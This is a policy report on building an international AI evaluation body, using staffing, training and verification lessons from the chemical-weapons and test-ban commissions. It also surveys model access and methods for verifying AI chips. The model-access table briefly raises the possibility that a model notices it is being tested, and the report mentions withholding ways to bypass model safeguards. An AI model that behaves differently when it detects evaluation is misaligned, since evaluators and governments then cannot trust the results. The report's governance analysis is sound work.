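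The argument for barring the interim head from the permanent post is stronger for an AI evaluation body. Its head will sometimes have to publish a bad result about a model from a powerful member's leading company, and a head who hopes for that member's vote might delay or soften the report. But good candidates may turn down a two-year job with no prospect of staying on, especially if no treaty is expected soon and the permanent post may never exist. A non-renewable term of four or five years, with no right to stand for the permanent post, would probably attract better people than Kenyon's terms and still keep the head independent. If a treaty took effect sooner, the 30-day clause could end the term early, with compensation.

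### Who chooses the leaders of the present AI bodies

By late 2026, no AI body had held a contest like the one in Vienna. Britain coordinates the evaluation network, so the British government decides which of its officials do the work. This is quick, but the other nine members have no vote on who is chosen. The UN's scientific panel relies on the UN for staff, so governments have no directorships there to bargain over.

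WAICO will need its own head, and China did not name one when it ratified the agreement. If the council appoints the head under its ordinary voting rule and starts with only three members, two of them could choose the head for all 38 signatories.

There will be no American rival for the job. No Western country signed the agreement in July, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. A more likely problem is that China, already the host, will hold too many of the important positions. The other founders could ask for an understanding like the one of 1993. If the first head is Chinese, the second should come from another member, and the directors of finance and personnel should not be Chinese. This promise is easiest to get now, while China still wants more countries to ratify.

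### American and Chinese candidates

Appointments would be harder for an evaluation body that included both the United States and China, because each would expect senior posts and neither would be likely to accept the other's national as head. The head would therefore almost certainly come from a third country. Both commissions set a precedent for this by choosing a national of a middle-sized power as head and giving the largest countries posts one level down.

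Disputes would start over the posts one level below the head. The United States took charge of administration in both commissions. In Vienna, that division handled finance, personnel and procurement. An AI body's director of administration would have a large say in hiring and in whose computing services the testers use, so China would have good reason to object to an American. The United States would object even more strongly to a Chinese director of evaluation, who could see unreleased American models and the results of dangerous tests.

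The founders could fill the senior posts according to how much sensitive material each one involves. The directors of evaluation and information security would handle the most sensitive material, so both could come from countries other than the United States and China. An American and a Chinese national could hold posts of equal rank in less sensitive areas, such as external relations and the development of public testing methods. Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore all belong to the evaluation network, so there are qualified people outside the two leading countries, though fewer of them.

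The drawback of this arrangement is that American developers might trust the body more if an American ran its security. If they made that a condition for access, the founders should probably accept it and offer China a post of similar weight. They should not promise either country the same post permanently. The 1997 rotation rule is useful because it lets a government accept today's list without committing to it permanently.

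The United States may not join at first, given its opposition to global governance of AI. If so, the founders could leave one senior position empty, as Kenyon did with the deputy's post. The vacancy would cost no money and would give the country an incentive to join. The founders should set a deadline, perhaps a year, after which the head could fill the position from any country.

The founders can divide posts by nationality and still select partly for competence. They could publish the skills required for each post before anyone bids, and require a government that wants a post to propose at least three people. The head would then choose among them. Governments would still know roughly how the posts were divided, which is what Russia wanted in 1996, but none could insist on a particular official. Small countries might struggle to find three candidates, so the founders could let several of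 them submit a joint list.

### Candidates from AI companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them. A former employee may own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. Rivals may also worry that what the body learns about their models will reach the old employer.

The head does not need to come from a developer. Hoffmann was a diplomat who had worked on verification during the negotiations, and Floyd had run the office that carries out Australia's treaty obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Both had dealt with the subject for years but had not built the instruments themselves. Someone who has led a national AI institute or negotiated testing agreements with companies would have a similar background.

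The director of evaluation is the most difficult appointment. Directors with a conflict of interest usually recuse themselves from decisions that affect their former employer, but this works poorly with so few companies. If five developers make most of the models worth testing, a director from one of them would miss about a fifth of the work. Even a report on a rival's model could help or hurt the former employer, because customers compare the companies' models. It would be safer to choose a director who has not worked for a developer in the past two or three years, even if that person has less technical knowledge.

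People who come straight from an AI company would be more useful in posts where they don't judge particular models. A former security engineer knows how a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could design the body's own security. A researcher who has built tests inside a company could help develop new ones, as long as others decided which models to test and what to publish.

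All candidates at director level should have to declare their financial interests to the members. They could do this in biographies like those the test ban commission circulated in 1997. Circulating the declarations three weeks before the members decide would give governments time to check them. The chemical weapons commission required the same notice for its working groups' recommendations. Successful candidates should sell their shares in AI companies before they start. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so the contract could set a deadline for selling them and keep the person away from that company's models until then.

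Rules for leaving the body are just as important. A director who can move to a developer the week after testing its model has a reason to be lenient. A ban of one or two years on working for any company whose models the director has evaluated would reduce this temptation, but it would put off candidates who could not easily earn a living elsewhere. The body could pay part of a former director's salary during the ban. With only half a dozen directors, this would be a small expense that the founders could include in the first budget.

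## Hiring and training technical staff on interim terms

A new body needs specialists who can inspect a factory or test a model, and it has to offer them jobs that may end at an unknown date. The chemical weapons commission had no secretariat when it first met in February 1993. In April 1997, shortly before the treaty took effect, it had 175 staff and nearly 150 trainee inspectors, but it had filled only about half of the posts added for the final months.

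### Borrowed rules and a loan that fell through

An organisation can't sign employment contracts until it has terms of employment, which take months to write. The commission avoided this delay by adopting the UN's staff regulations and rules at its first session, for use until it had its own. Its own regulations date from that autumn, and the detailed rules are among the papers of its sixth session, in April 1994.

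Pensions took longer because the commission wanted to join the UN's pension fund and first had to negotiate admission. In the meantime, according to the OPCW's report of the session, it authorised Kenyon to set up a provident fund, a savings scheme that pays out when an employee leaves. Staff would put in 7.9 per cent of their pay and the commission 15.8 per cent. A commercial insurer would cover disability and widows' pensions, and a group policy would cover health care.

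The fund was meant to be temporary, but a job notice from May 1997 still mentions deductions for it. This may not have hurt staff much, because someone who leaves after two years can take the savings with them, whereas two years in a pension scheme usually earn very little.

Kenyon had also expected the UN to lend him three professional staff for six months, for which its budget papers had allowed $253,600. The UN could not release them, so he looked for recently retired UN officials instead. The founders of an AI body could start that search before the first session. Retired administrators from The Hague or Vienna know how an international payroll works, and they are unlikely to mind that the job is temporary.

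### Half the new posts empty

The commission originally had 123 posts, of which 66 were professional and 57 clerical or support. The 65th ratification started a second phase of hiring, for another 106 posts.

The OPCW Preparatory Commission reported that "175 Phase II posts" were filled by 11 April 1997, 18 days before the treaty took effect. That figure must include the original posts, since the second phase added only 106. The original posts were full apart from temporary vacancies, so the secretariat had filled roughly 52 of the new ones in 162 days.

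| Date | Authorised posts | Filled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 31 October 1996 | 123 | Nearly all |
| 11 April 1997 | 229 | 175 |
| November 1998 | 491 | 476 |

The last row comes from Feakes (1999), *The Future BTWC Organisation*, a paper on what a planned biological weapons organisation could learn from the OPCW. Feakes reports that the OPCW grew from around 200 people to 500 within a few months while it was already sending out inspectors, and still seemed to be adjusting to this growth a year and a half later. Hiring one employee could cost 65,000 guilders, or about $32,500. The personnel, training and finance branches together employed 38 people.

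An AI body that expects to grow quickly should hire recruiters before testers. It can also advertise posts and hold interviews before it has the money for salaries, so only job offers have to wait.

### Why specialists hesitate

The OPCW had many applicants overall but too few with particular skills. It received up to 1,500 applications for its second training course and chose 79 people (OPCW 1998). When the secretariat began planning that course in May 1997, it wanted 40 specialists in chemical weapons and munitions but had only nine on its reserve list. It also wanted ten paramedics, and none had applied.

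The terms in the OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) help explain why experienced people might stay away. A chemical engineer needed at least six years of practical work in a plant to qualify for the lower of two grades. Trainees would get $2,526 a month plus a daily allowance during a training course of about 20 weeks, while an inspector at that grade who was single earned about $4,400 a month. At the end of the course, the director-general could decide not to appoint any of them. A person with a permanent job would have had to give it up, or persuade their employer to keep it open, for a chance of a fixed-term contract.

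People hired before entry into force took a further risk, because the commission itself would dissolve. Its expert group on personnel reduced the uncertainty a little in January 1996 by agreeing on three-year contracts as the basic policy for the permanent organisation, according to the OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission*. But nobody could promise that the new director-general would keep a particular employee. (How staff move to the permanent organisation is a matter for the handover.)

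An AI body could offer staff more certainty with a fixed three-year contract that pays compensation if the body closes or loses its funding early. This would move most of the risk from the employee to the body's members. For a tester earning $130,000 a year, six months' compensation would cost $65,000, which is small compared with the cost of leaving the post empty.

Nationality was another obstacle to hiring. The commission had no formal quotas, but its members watched the balance of nationalities closely. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1993) records that in December 1993 the commission reviewed a breakdown of the professional staff by nationality and encouraged Kenyon to keep correcting the imbalance. The Latin American states urged him to hire more of their nationals. Feakes reports that delegations sometimes lobbied hard even over vacancies at the lower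 inspector grade, and that members created or upgraded posts to make room for people from countries that had just ratified.

In August 1998 Western countries still had 34 per cent of the professional posts, compared with 12 per cent for Latin America and the Caribbean and 8 per cent for Africa. Feakes attributes the under-representation of developing countries partly to a lack of qualified candidates. This problem would be worse in AI, because a few companies employ many of the people with experience of advanced models.

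### Teaching people what they had never seen

Training was the commission's best way to address the shortage. According to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), only a few of the people hired in the first two groups had experience with chemical weapons or their production. The secretariat recruited engineers, chemists and munitions experts and taught them this subject, relying heavily on the few states that had chemical weapons or protection programmes. This let the secretariat look for candidates in many more countries.

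Preparing the course took three years. The commission approved the three training modules in December 1993 and asked for a procedure to certify courses that member states offered to run. The trainees' letter of appointment and secrecy agreement were ready in January 1996. The first lessons began on 12 January 1997, and much of the teaching took place in 14 countries, including China, India, Russia and Britain. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Agreement for the training course for OPCW inspector and inspection assistant candidates* (1997) is dated 16 January, four days after the course started.

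The commission also had to guess which countries would ratify, because the permanent organisation could employ only citizens of states that had joined the treaty. A month before the course, 67 of the 160 signatories had ratified, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1996). In May 1997, 25 of the 146 people then on the course came from countries that still had not ratified. The director-general appointed 114 of the other 121 as inspectors or assistants and kept the remaining seven on probation.

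Some of the 25 did get jobs later, presumably after their governments ratified. The course eventually produced 126 inspectors and assistants, so at least five must have come from that group. For the second course, the OPCW accepted only people whose countries would have joined before training began. If the first course cost as much per person as the second (97,560 guilders), training those 25 people cost about 2.4 million guilders, or $1.2 million. That was a reasonable risk when nobody knew who would ratify. An AI body that hires people of any nationality would not risk training people it could not hire because their countries had not joined.

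Later courses were much shorter. The 20 inspectors who joined in early 2004 had seven weeks of training, almost all of it at headquarters, because members provided no extra money. About 100 staff helped teach them on top of their normal work. The secretariat thought this could succeed only if the newcomers then joined teams with very experienced inspectors, and there had been no such inspectors in 1997.

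An AI evaluation body would also start without experienced staff, but the national institutes already have some. The first recruits could spend several months working in two or three of those institutes, and later groups could train for a few weeks and then join an experienced team. The body should confirm contracts only after people pass the course, as the OPCW (2013) required of new inspectors, who also had six months' probation. This is better for trainees than the 1997 arrangement because they are already employees and draw a salary.

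### Advice from the nuclear inspectors

On 23 March 1993, while the commission was still settling in, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, brought together eight people with long experience of the IAEA to discuss what the chemical weapons organisation should learn from it. They covered recruitment, training and personnel policy, among other subjects. Their main conclusion, in the center's *Administering the Chemical Weapons Convention*, was that dull administrative work had often decided whether the agency's inspection programmes succeeded. They advised several times against copying the agency's administrative procedures, which they thought could cause numerous problems over the years.

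One reason for caution was that the two organisations did different work. The IAEA also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, so only about 200 of its 2,135 staff in 1992 were full-time inspectors. The OPCW had 209 inspectors in a staff of under 500 at the end of 1998. Personnel rules for a large agency where about one employee in ten is an inspector may suit office work better than travel at short notice.

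The commission followed this advice only in part. By February 1995 its experts were drafting staff rules for the permanent organisation. They started from the UN's common system of pay and benefits, which the IAEA also uses, and looked for ways to make it cheaper. An AI body would probably borrow existing rules too, because this saves so much time. But it should set a date, perhaps 18 months after its first session, for replacing the ones that do not suit technical staff, because temporary rules tend to last. The permanent OPCW adopted interim staff rules in May 1997 and was still using them at the end of 1998.

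### The seven-year limit

Those interim rules left open whether people could make a career at the OPCW. In July 1999, members made it a "non-career organisation", where most professional staff may serve for at most seven years in total. Clerical staff and the language services are exempt.

Feakes, writing shortly before that decision, explains that some influential members, who paid much of the budget, wanted a lean secretariat rather than a bloated bureaucracy that guaranteed a "job for life". Regular departures also free posts for countries that have few, so no country could hold its 1997 posts for thirty years. A tenure limit may also make staff more independent near the end of their service, when they no longer need to please anyone to be renewed, although by then they may be looking for a job with a government or a company.

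The OPCW (2003) put the limit into effect by requiring an average of one seventh of the staff concerned to leave each year. The direct cost is modest. With 209 inspectors, about 30 would have to be replaced annually, which at Feakes's figures for recruitment and training would cost 4.9 million guilders, or 3.5 per cent of the 1999 budget. The loss of knowledge is harder to estimate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the limit already causes a "brain drain", but give no figures.

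The members' own behaviour is better evidence. They have made one exception after another:

- The 2003 decision let the director-general keep some people beyond seven years until 2009.
- In 2011 the OPCW allowed exceptions for verification and inspection work until April 2016, calling this a "one-time measure".
- The OPCW (2022) adopted a separate decision on rehiring former inspectors.
- In November 2023 members let the director-general extend up to ten people's service by as much as three years.
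- The OPCW (2025) opened up to 20 posts to former staff, normally after a break of three years. They can return once, for another seven years, and members will review the policy in 2027.

The 2023 talks show why members loosened the rule instead of dropping it. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes, but some blocked the general rehiring of former staff because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. Governments that had waited for vacancies did not want former staff to fill them.

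A seven-year limit on employment would probably matter less for AI testers, since companies are likely to hire many of them away sooner. It could do more harm among the staff who handle confidential models and negotiate access, because their knowledge stays useful when the tests change. The founders could leave the limit out at first and spread posts among countries through recruitment. If members insist on a limit, the seven years should start when the permanent organisation does, so that the preparatory years do not count against the most knowledgeable staff.

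### Secondment and the inspectors in Iraq

Secondment, the loan of an employee by a government or institute, avoids most of these difficulties. The lender usually keeps paying the salary and holds the person's job open. Someone who is already trained and has security clearance can start within weeks. When the loan ends, the lender gets back an employee who knows how the international body works.

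The chemical weapons commission used secondment sparingly. Some member states lent it staff free of charge, and two research organisations, the Harvard Sussex Program and the Monterey Institute, provided a researcher and an intern. Feakes worked at the OPCW for 16 months while employed by Harvard Sussex. His paper is more candid than most official papers about the organisation's early problems, and having an outside employer may have made it easier for him to be so.

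The drawback of secondment is divided loyalty. Seconded inspectors know that their next promotion depends on their own government, which may ask what they have seen. Even if they refuse to answer, the inspected country has reason to suspect them.

UNSCOM in Iraq is the best-known case of an inspection body using government-supplied inspectors. The United States used UNSCOM's inspections for surveillance, which gave Iraq a legitimate grievance and damaged trust in inspectors who had done nothing wrong.

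The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. Resolution 1284 required the new inspectors to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them from taking instructions from any government. The UN paid them with revenue from Iraqi oil exports. UNMOVIC also trained a roster of experts who kept their ordinary jobs until it called on them.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
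|---|---|---|
| Main source of inspectors | Loans from governments | UN employees and a trained roster |
| Who paid them | Mostly their governments | The UN, from Iraqi oil revenue |
| Time to prepare | Weeks | Almost three years |
| Main weakness | Divided loyalty | Slow to build |

The comparison favours UN-paid staff, but pay was not the only difference. UNMOVIC had time to recruit and train carefully because Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002. They left in March 2003, before the invasion, so there was much less time for anyone to misuse the inspections. UNMOVIC also had a source of money that no AI body will have. A UN salary also does not stop a government from approaching its own citizens on the staff.

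For a preparatory body, though, lack of access has the same advantage it had for UNMOVIC. While nobody has to be inspected, the body can use staff on loan to write procedures and develop tests, and gradually replace those staff with its own employees before the work becomes sensitive. The founding document could require, for example, that no more than a third of the testers be on loan by the end of the second year.

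### What AI evaluators earn

Pay is the obvious difficulty in hiring technical staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They cite no source for either range.

Job advertisements support the lower figure. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3) Inspectorate Division* offered $79,869 in 2019, including a cost-of-living supplement. Even senior managers earn far less than the engineers. The OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2)*, from 2026, offered an estimated $15,952 a month, or about $191,000 a year. The organisation reopened that vacancy to attract more candidates, although pay may not have been the reason it needed them.

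The OPCW quotes these salaries after tax, so they are worth more than they look. If the engineer pays a third of a salary in tax, an inspector's $130,000 is equivalent to $195,000 before tax. The lowest engineering salary in the estimate is then about two and a half times the highest inspector salary, instead of nearly four times.

The engineers' pay range is also a poor guide to what evaluators would cost, because it describes senior people who build frontier models, and an evaluation body needs few of them. Much of the body's work is writing test environments, checking results and judging whether a model's answer would really help somebody make a weapon. Security researchers, biologists and ordinary software engineers can do this, and most of them earn less than $500,000. Pay at national AI institutes would be a better benchmark, since those institutes have already persuaded technical people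 to work for a government. An international body would also find it easiest to recruit from them.

### Paying more, borrowing people and calling on experts

Even so, the UN scale is probably too low for the few testers who must understand a frontier model as well as its developers do. Paying 20 of them $300,000 each after tax, equivalent to $450,000 before tax, would cost $6 million a year. That is $3.4 million more than paying them $130,000 each, or about 7 per cent of a $50 million budget.

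The political difficulty is greater, because these testers would earn more than their own director and governments with low civil service salaries would help pay them. In December 1993 the chemical weapons commission refused to go beyond its standard benefits, but it left open extra incentives for "specific categories" of professional staff and asked Kenyon to investigate whether it would have trouble recruiting or keeping them. An AI body could offer such incentives from the start by paying a separate allowance for a short list of skills, which members review every year. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts with a similar allowance on top of the civil service salary.

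Rotations from the national institutes would be cheaper. A three-month rotation would achieve little, because the person would spend much of it learning the body's procedures and waiting for access to confidential systems. Rotations of 12 to 18 months would leave time for real work. Small institutes may struggle to spare anyone for that long, so the body could reimburse the person's salary and let the institute hire a replacement. Reimbursement would also reduce the institute's influence over the person, but some would remain because they would still have a job there to return to.

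Some rotating testers would come from countries whose companies compete with the developer under test. Barring them from every such test would leave them with little to do, so it would be more practical to form teams from at least three countries and require every member to sign the results. A tester who wanted to soften or exaggerate a finding would then have to persuade colleagues with different interests.

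For rare skills, a roster of experts available for short assignments is better than hiring staff or borrowing them for long periods. An evaluation body may need a virologist for two weeks and then not again for six months. In March 1997, weeks before the treaty took effect, the chemical weapons secretariat invited states to nominate experts to investigate alleged chemical attacks. Its members had already had to discuss which privileges and immunities such experts would have, because a person on a short mission is not an ordinary employee.

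People on a roster may be busy when the body needs them, especially in an emergency that also affects their regular employer. The body should list several people for each skill and pay them a small annual fee to stay available. It should also run an exercise with them at least once a year. Otherwise, the list will soon contain people who have changed jobs or no longer know how current models behave.

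### Former employers and future ones

Testers need looser rules on conflicts of interest than directors do. A gap of two or three years between leaving a developer and joining the body, like the one suggested for the director of evaluation, would leave a tester's technical knowledge badly out of date. The body could hire testers directly from a company and keep them away from that company's models for the first year or two. Managers can easily give them other work because the body will have several developers to cover.

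Departures are the bigger problem, because a tester who joins a developer may know the weaknesses of every rival's unreleased model. A secrecy agreement helps, but breaches are hard to prove. With a paid break of six months before joining a developer, some of that knowledge would become outdated. The breaks would cost $750,000 a year if five of the 20 highly paid testers left annually. A longer break would protect secrets better, but it would discourage applicants, and many courts are reluctant to enforce long ones.

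A break also fits badly with a strict limit on service. It is a lot to ask of staff that they leave after seven years and then stay away from the main employers in their field. If members want both rules, the body should pay staff for the whole break.

### Security vetting

Vetting would probably have to cover most of the technical staff. By October 1998, states had marked 93 per cent of the pages they declared to the OPCW as confidential, mostly in the two highest categories, so hardly anyone could do verification work without seeing confidential material. The OPCW required applicants for its 1998 course to supply any information relevant to their suitability, or let the secretariat collect it. Applicants also had to sign a secrecy agreement, and their governments had to confirm their citizenship.

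Unreleased models would be more tempting to steal than most factory records, and an international body has no intelligence service to run thorough background checks. National governments can run them, but this lets each government quietly block its own citizens from being hired. A government could refuse clearance to a critic, or approve someone because they had agreed to report back. Other members may also distrust these clearances. American and Chinese developers, for example, would be unlikely to accept a clearance from the other's government as sufficient.

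The founders could treat national clearance as evidence without making it decisive. The body's own security office would check finances, past employers and references, and a candidate whose government refused clearance could ask an independent panel to review the case. Once hired, testers should see only the models and results they need for their current work. They could run the most dangerous tests on the developer's premises, so nobody would have to carry model weights or working attack instructions out of the building. These limits would reduce the damage a disloyal employee could do, whichever government had approved them.

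Vetting takes time, and good candidates will not wait indefinitely. The body should begin vetting when it draws up a shortlist, and give new staff public benchmarks and open-weight models to work on until their clearance arrives.

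## Doing technical work without a right of access

A body's technical staff can start useful work before anyone is obliged to give them access. They can install instruments where a government agrees, practise inspections with volunteers and write the procedures for later inspections. The test ban commission in Vienna has worked this way for almost thirty years, and its experience also shows the limits of relying on consent.

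### A monitoring system built by consent

The test ban treaty lists 321 monitoring stations. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of them as meeting its technical requirements, according to the CTBTO. Eight more were complete but uncertified, seven were under construction or in contract talks, and work on 13 had not started. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases such as xenon.

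Certification takes time even after a station works. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes how an American crew sailed to Antarctica to install a station that began sending data in March 2026. The commission certified it on 5 October. The same article gives the standard for each station as at least 98 per cent uptime. Most of the network falls short of that standard, with average data availability in 2024 ranging from 84 per cent for the auxiliary seismic stations to 97.5 per cent for infrasound, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

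The stations depend on the goodwill of 89 host countries. Only 50 of these have signed an agreement with the commission about their stations, and 42 of the agreements are in force. The agreements exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties, which speeds up repairs.

Voluntary cooperation can survive a political dispute. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 stations and laboratories, and the last of its 32 went into service in December 2023, a month after Russia revoked its ratification. Robert Floyd, the commission's executive secretary, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia still runs its stations and sends the data to Vienna. But the treaty is not in force, so the commission would have little recourse if Russia stopped.

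The system's best-known successes are North Korea's nuclear tests. On 3 September 2017 more than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of an explosion near the country's test site, as CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* records. Analysts first put its magnitude at 5.8 and later at 6.1. That correction matters a great deal for the estimated size of the bomb. NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, from the Norwegian institute that analyses such data, uses this relation, with the yield in kilotons of TNT:

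magnitude = 0.75 × log₁₀(yield) + 4.3

A magnitude of 6.1 gives about 250 kilotons, while 5.8 would have given 100. The constant 4.3 is also uncertain. NORSAR used the value for a Russian test site because nobody has reliable yields for tests at the North Korean site, and raising it by 0.1 would cut the estimate to about 185 kilotons.

Seismic data can show that there was an explosion but not that it was nuclear. To confirm that, monitoring stations have to detect airborne radioactivity. According to the CTBTO, 94 seismic stations recorded North Korea's test of February 2013, and stations in Japan and Russia later confirmed that it was nuclear by detecting radioactive xenon. CTBTO members had received the first data before North Korea announced the test.

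North Korea has never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the treaty's preparatory commission in Vienna did not need its permission to detect its nuclear tests. Seismic waves from the tests reached monitoring stations in countries that had agreed to host them. A forbidden AI training run produces no equivalent signal for other countries to detect. An AI body that works by consent will therefore know much less about those who refuse to cooperate than the commission does.

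### Rehearsing inspections

Until the treaty is in force, the commission can only rehearse on-site inspections with a willing host. Its exercise in Namibia in autumn 2026 was the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part over six weeks, with some 150 tonnes of equipment.

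Floyd told Kommersant that, for the exercise, an international group of experts writes a scenario and plants evidence in the desert, without using any nuclear material. One team plays the inspectors, and other participants play the inspected state and the states that asked for the inspection. Summers calls the scenario group an external task force in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. Keeping this group separate from the inspectors helps prevent them from learning the scenario in advance.

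In Jordan, the inspectors started with satellite images and archive material. They then flew over the area, set up seismometers and measured radiation on the ground, which narrowed the search to just over 20 patches of land. At one of these they found radioactive traces typical of a nuclear explosion and geophysical measurements consistent with a recent underground blast, according to Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014).

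A host can withdraw. In February 2025, Sri Lanka told the commission that it could not host the next exercise. The commission turned to Namibia, which had made an offer in 2022, and postponed the exercise to 2026. An AI body should keep a second volunteer in reserve, particularly if its first is a company whose management may change its mind.

These exercises are good tests of equipment, logistics and teamwork, but weaker tests of how a government would behave if it had broken the treaty, because the people playing the inspected state have no bomb programme to hide.

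### What the chemical weapons commission could and could not settle

The chemical weapons commission bought its 15,000 items of equipment, opened a laboratory, and wrote rules for using them. For example, a national laboratory that wanted to analyse samples for the OPCW needed a recognised quality system and accreditation, and had to pass regular tests on control samples.

Some rules limited what the inspectors could learn. Infrared instruments can identify many substances besides chemical weapons, including a factory's trade secrets. The working group on verification therefore noted that, outside weapons sites, the instruments would probably need software that reports only whether a particular substance is present. The inspected state also had to be able to take note of whatever the equipment recorded. Tools for inspecting AI will need similar limits.

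The OPCW Preparatory Commission ended its work with 63 numbered items unresolved. The table lists some of them next to what the Commission had agreed on the same subject.

| Subject | Settled | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Specifications, border checks and use on site | The official list of approved equipment |
| Stored weapons | How to decide the frequency of inspections | The model agreement with a storage site |
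| Destruction of weapons | Guidelines for the inspectors' activities | The figure at which destruction counts as complete |
| Challenge inspections | Request forms and signs of an abusive request | When to notify the inspected state, and who pays for abuse |
| Confidentiality | Classification and release of information | Which courts may try staff who leak secrets, and compensation for leaks |
| Chemical industry | Verification at plants handling several classes of chemicals | Rules for low concentrations and for castor bean plants |

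The final report gives no reasons, but the pattern is fairly clear. The commission mostly settled how inspectors should do the work everyone expected of them. The questions it left unresolved tended to decide which places would be inspected, who would pay and what would count as a violation. For example, castor beans contain the poison ricin, so a rule on processing plants would burden the countries that have them. Because the commission worked by consensus, any one of those countries could block the rule.

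Even questions that look technical can have this effect. A figure defining complete destruction determines when a country has met its obligation. The commission had no approved equipment list, even though it had already bought the equipment for training and evaluation. An approved list would determine what inspectors could carry into real factories, and governments were evidently more cautious about that.

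An AI body should expect the same difficulty with thresholds. Its members may soon agree on how to count chips or test hacking skill, but not on how many chips should make a data centre subject to inspection or which score shows that a model is too dangerous. The staff can still help by working out how many known data centres or models each proposed threshold would cover, so that governments can compare the proposals.

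### What the evaluation network has agreed

The evaluation network has so far agreed mainly on methods. Its 2025 joint test of AI agents revealed faulty test environments and unreliable AI graders. The practices its members have since endorsed would catch many such faults.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AISI in February 2026, sets out eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out and whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use. They should publish enough for others to repeat the test, and check their results even when money is short, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. Each evaluation needs its own description, a headline that non-specialists can understand and an estimate of uncertainty. Evaluators should also consider other languages and cultures,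 where a model's safeguards may work less well.

The members did not agree on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, what to test first with limited resources, or which information to share. They were also unsure how flexible report templates should be and how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, rather than the model alone.

Later in 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, which is meant for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable, and the logs evaluators should keep. It also explains how to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

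Three members addressed open questions in their own papers. The French institute recommends starting from the decision a result will inform, and running cheap tests before expensive ones. The Singaporean institute advises building realistic test environments for whole systems and grading with a combination of fixed rules, AI and humans. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to share as much as possible but withhold dangerous datasets and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. These are the views of individual institutes, not network policy.

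The agreements were probably easier to reach because no institute has to give up its own methods and no developer faces consequences for a bad result. They are still valuable preparation. If two institutes later disagree about a dangerous model, common settings and logs will help them find out whether the model or the test caused the difference.

### Model access and what a company can withhold

Evaluators need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before its release. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The model typically stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluators send it tasks over a secure connection. A contract settles how long they have, which versions they may use and what they must keep secret.

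The company decides how much to offer, and each omission leaves a particular gap in the results.

| What the company withholds | What testers then cannot establish |
|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it |
| The model's written reasoning | How it reached an answer, or whether it noticed the test |
| Permission to retrain it | What a thief with the weights could make it do |
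| Enough time before release | Whether the developer's repairs work |
| Proof of the model's identity | Whether customers will get the same model |
| Models for internal use only | Anything about them |

Voluntary access can also penalise openness. Testers who see more will usually find more faults, so the most cooperative company may get the worst report. The body could reduce this problem by running the same tests on every company's public models and publishing those results together. It would publish results from deeper access separately, and each report would list what the company had refused to provide.

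Companies can also volunteer information instead of access. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares this to a scheme under which states voluntarily give trade data to the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding incidents of misuse, participation in outside audits and detailed results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. She rates the idea as moderately feasible because it depends on companies' willingness, though she thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them. A preparatory body could publish a standard form to make omissions easier to notice.

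### Which verification methods are ready to try

Most of the tools that verification will need do not exist yet. In a MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how states could locate AI chips, check that nobody was using them for a banned training run, and trust evaluations of each other's models. They found that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but the vast majority of methods needed years of research and development.

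| Method | How it works | Readiness in Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras | Usable at once |
| Bandwidth limits | Groups of chips can exchange enough data with the outside to answer users, but not enough to train a model together | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Attached monitor | A secure processor beside each AI chip checks what it is computing | Under two years to design and test one version |
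| Remote location checks | A chip answers signals from several servers, and the delays indicate where it is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeat runs | A verifier repeats some of the declared computations | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Certified evaluations | Protected hardware runs only agreed tests and confirms which model it is running | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |

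These estimates assume that somebody does the work. An attached monitor begun in November 2024, when the report appeared, could have been ready by now, but MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report still describes the monitor as a proposed design. The *Summary* also warns that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so a certificate could guarantee that the right model was tested without showing that the test was any good.

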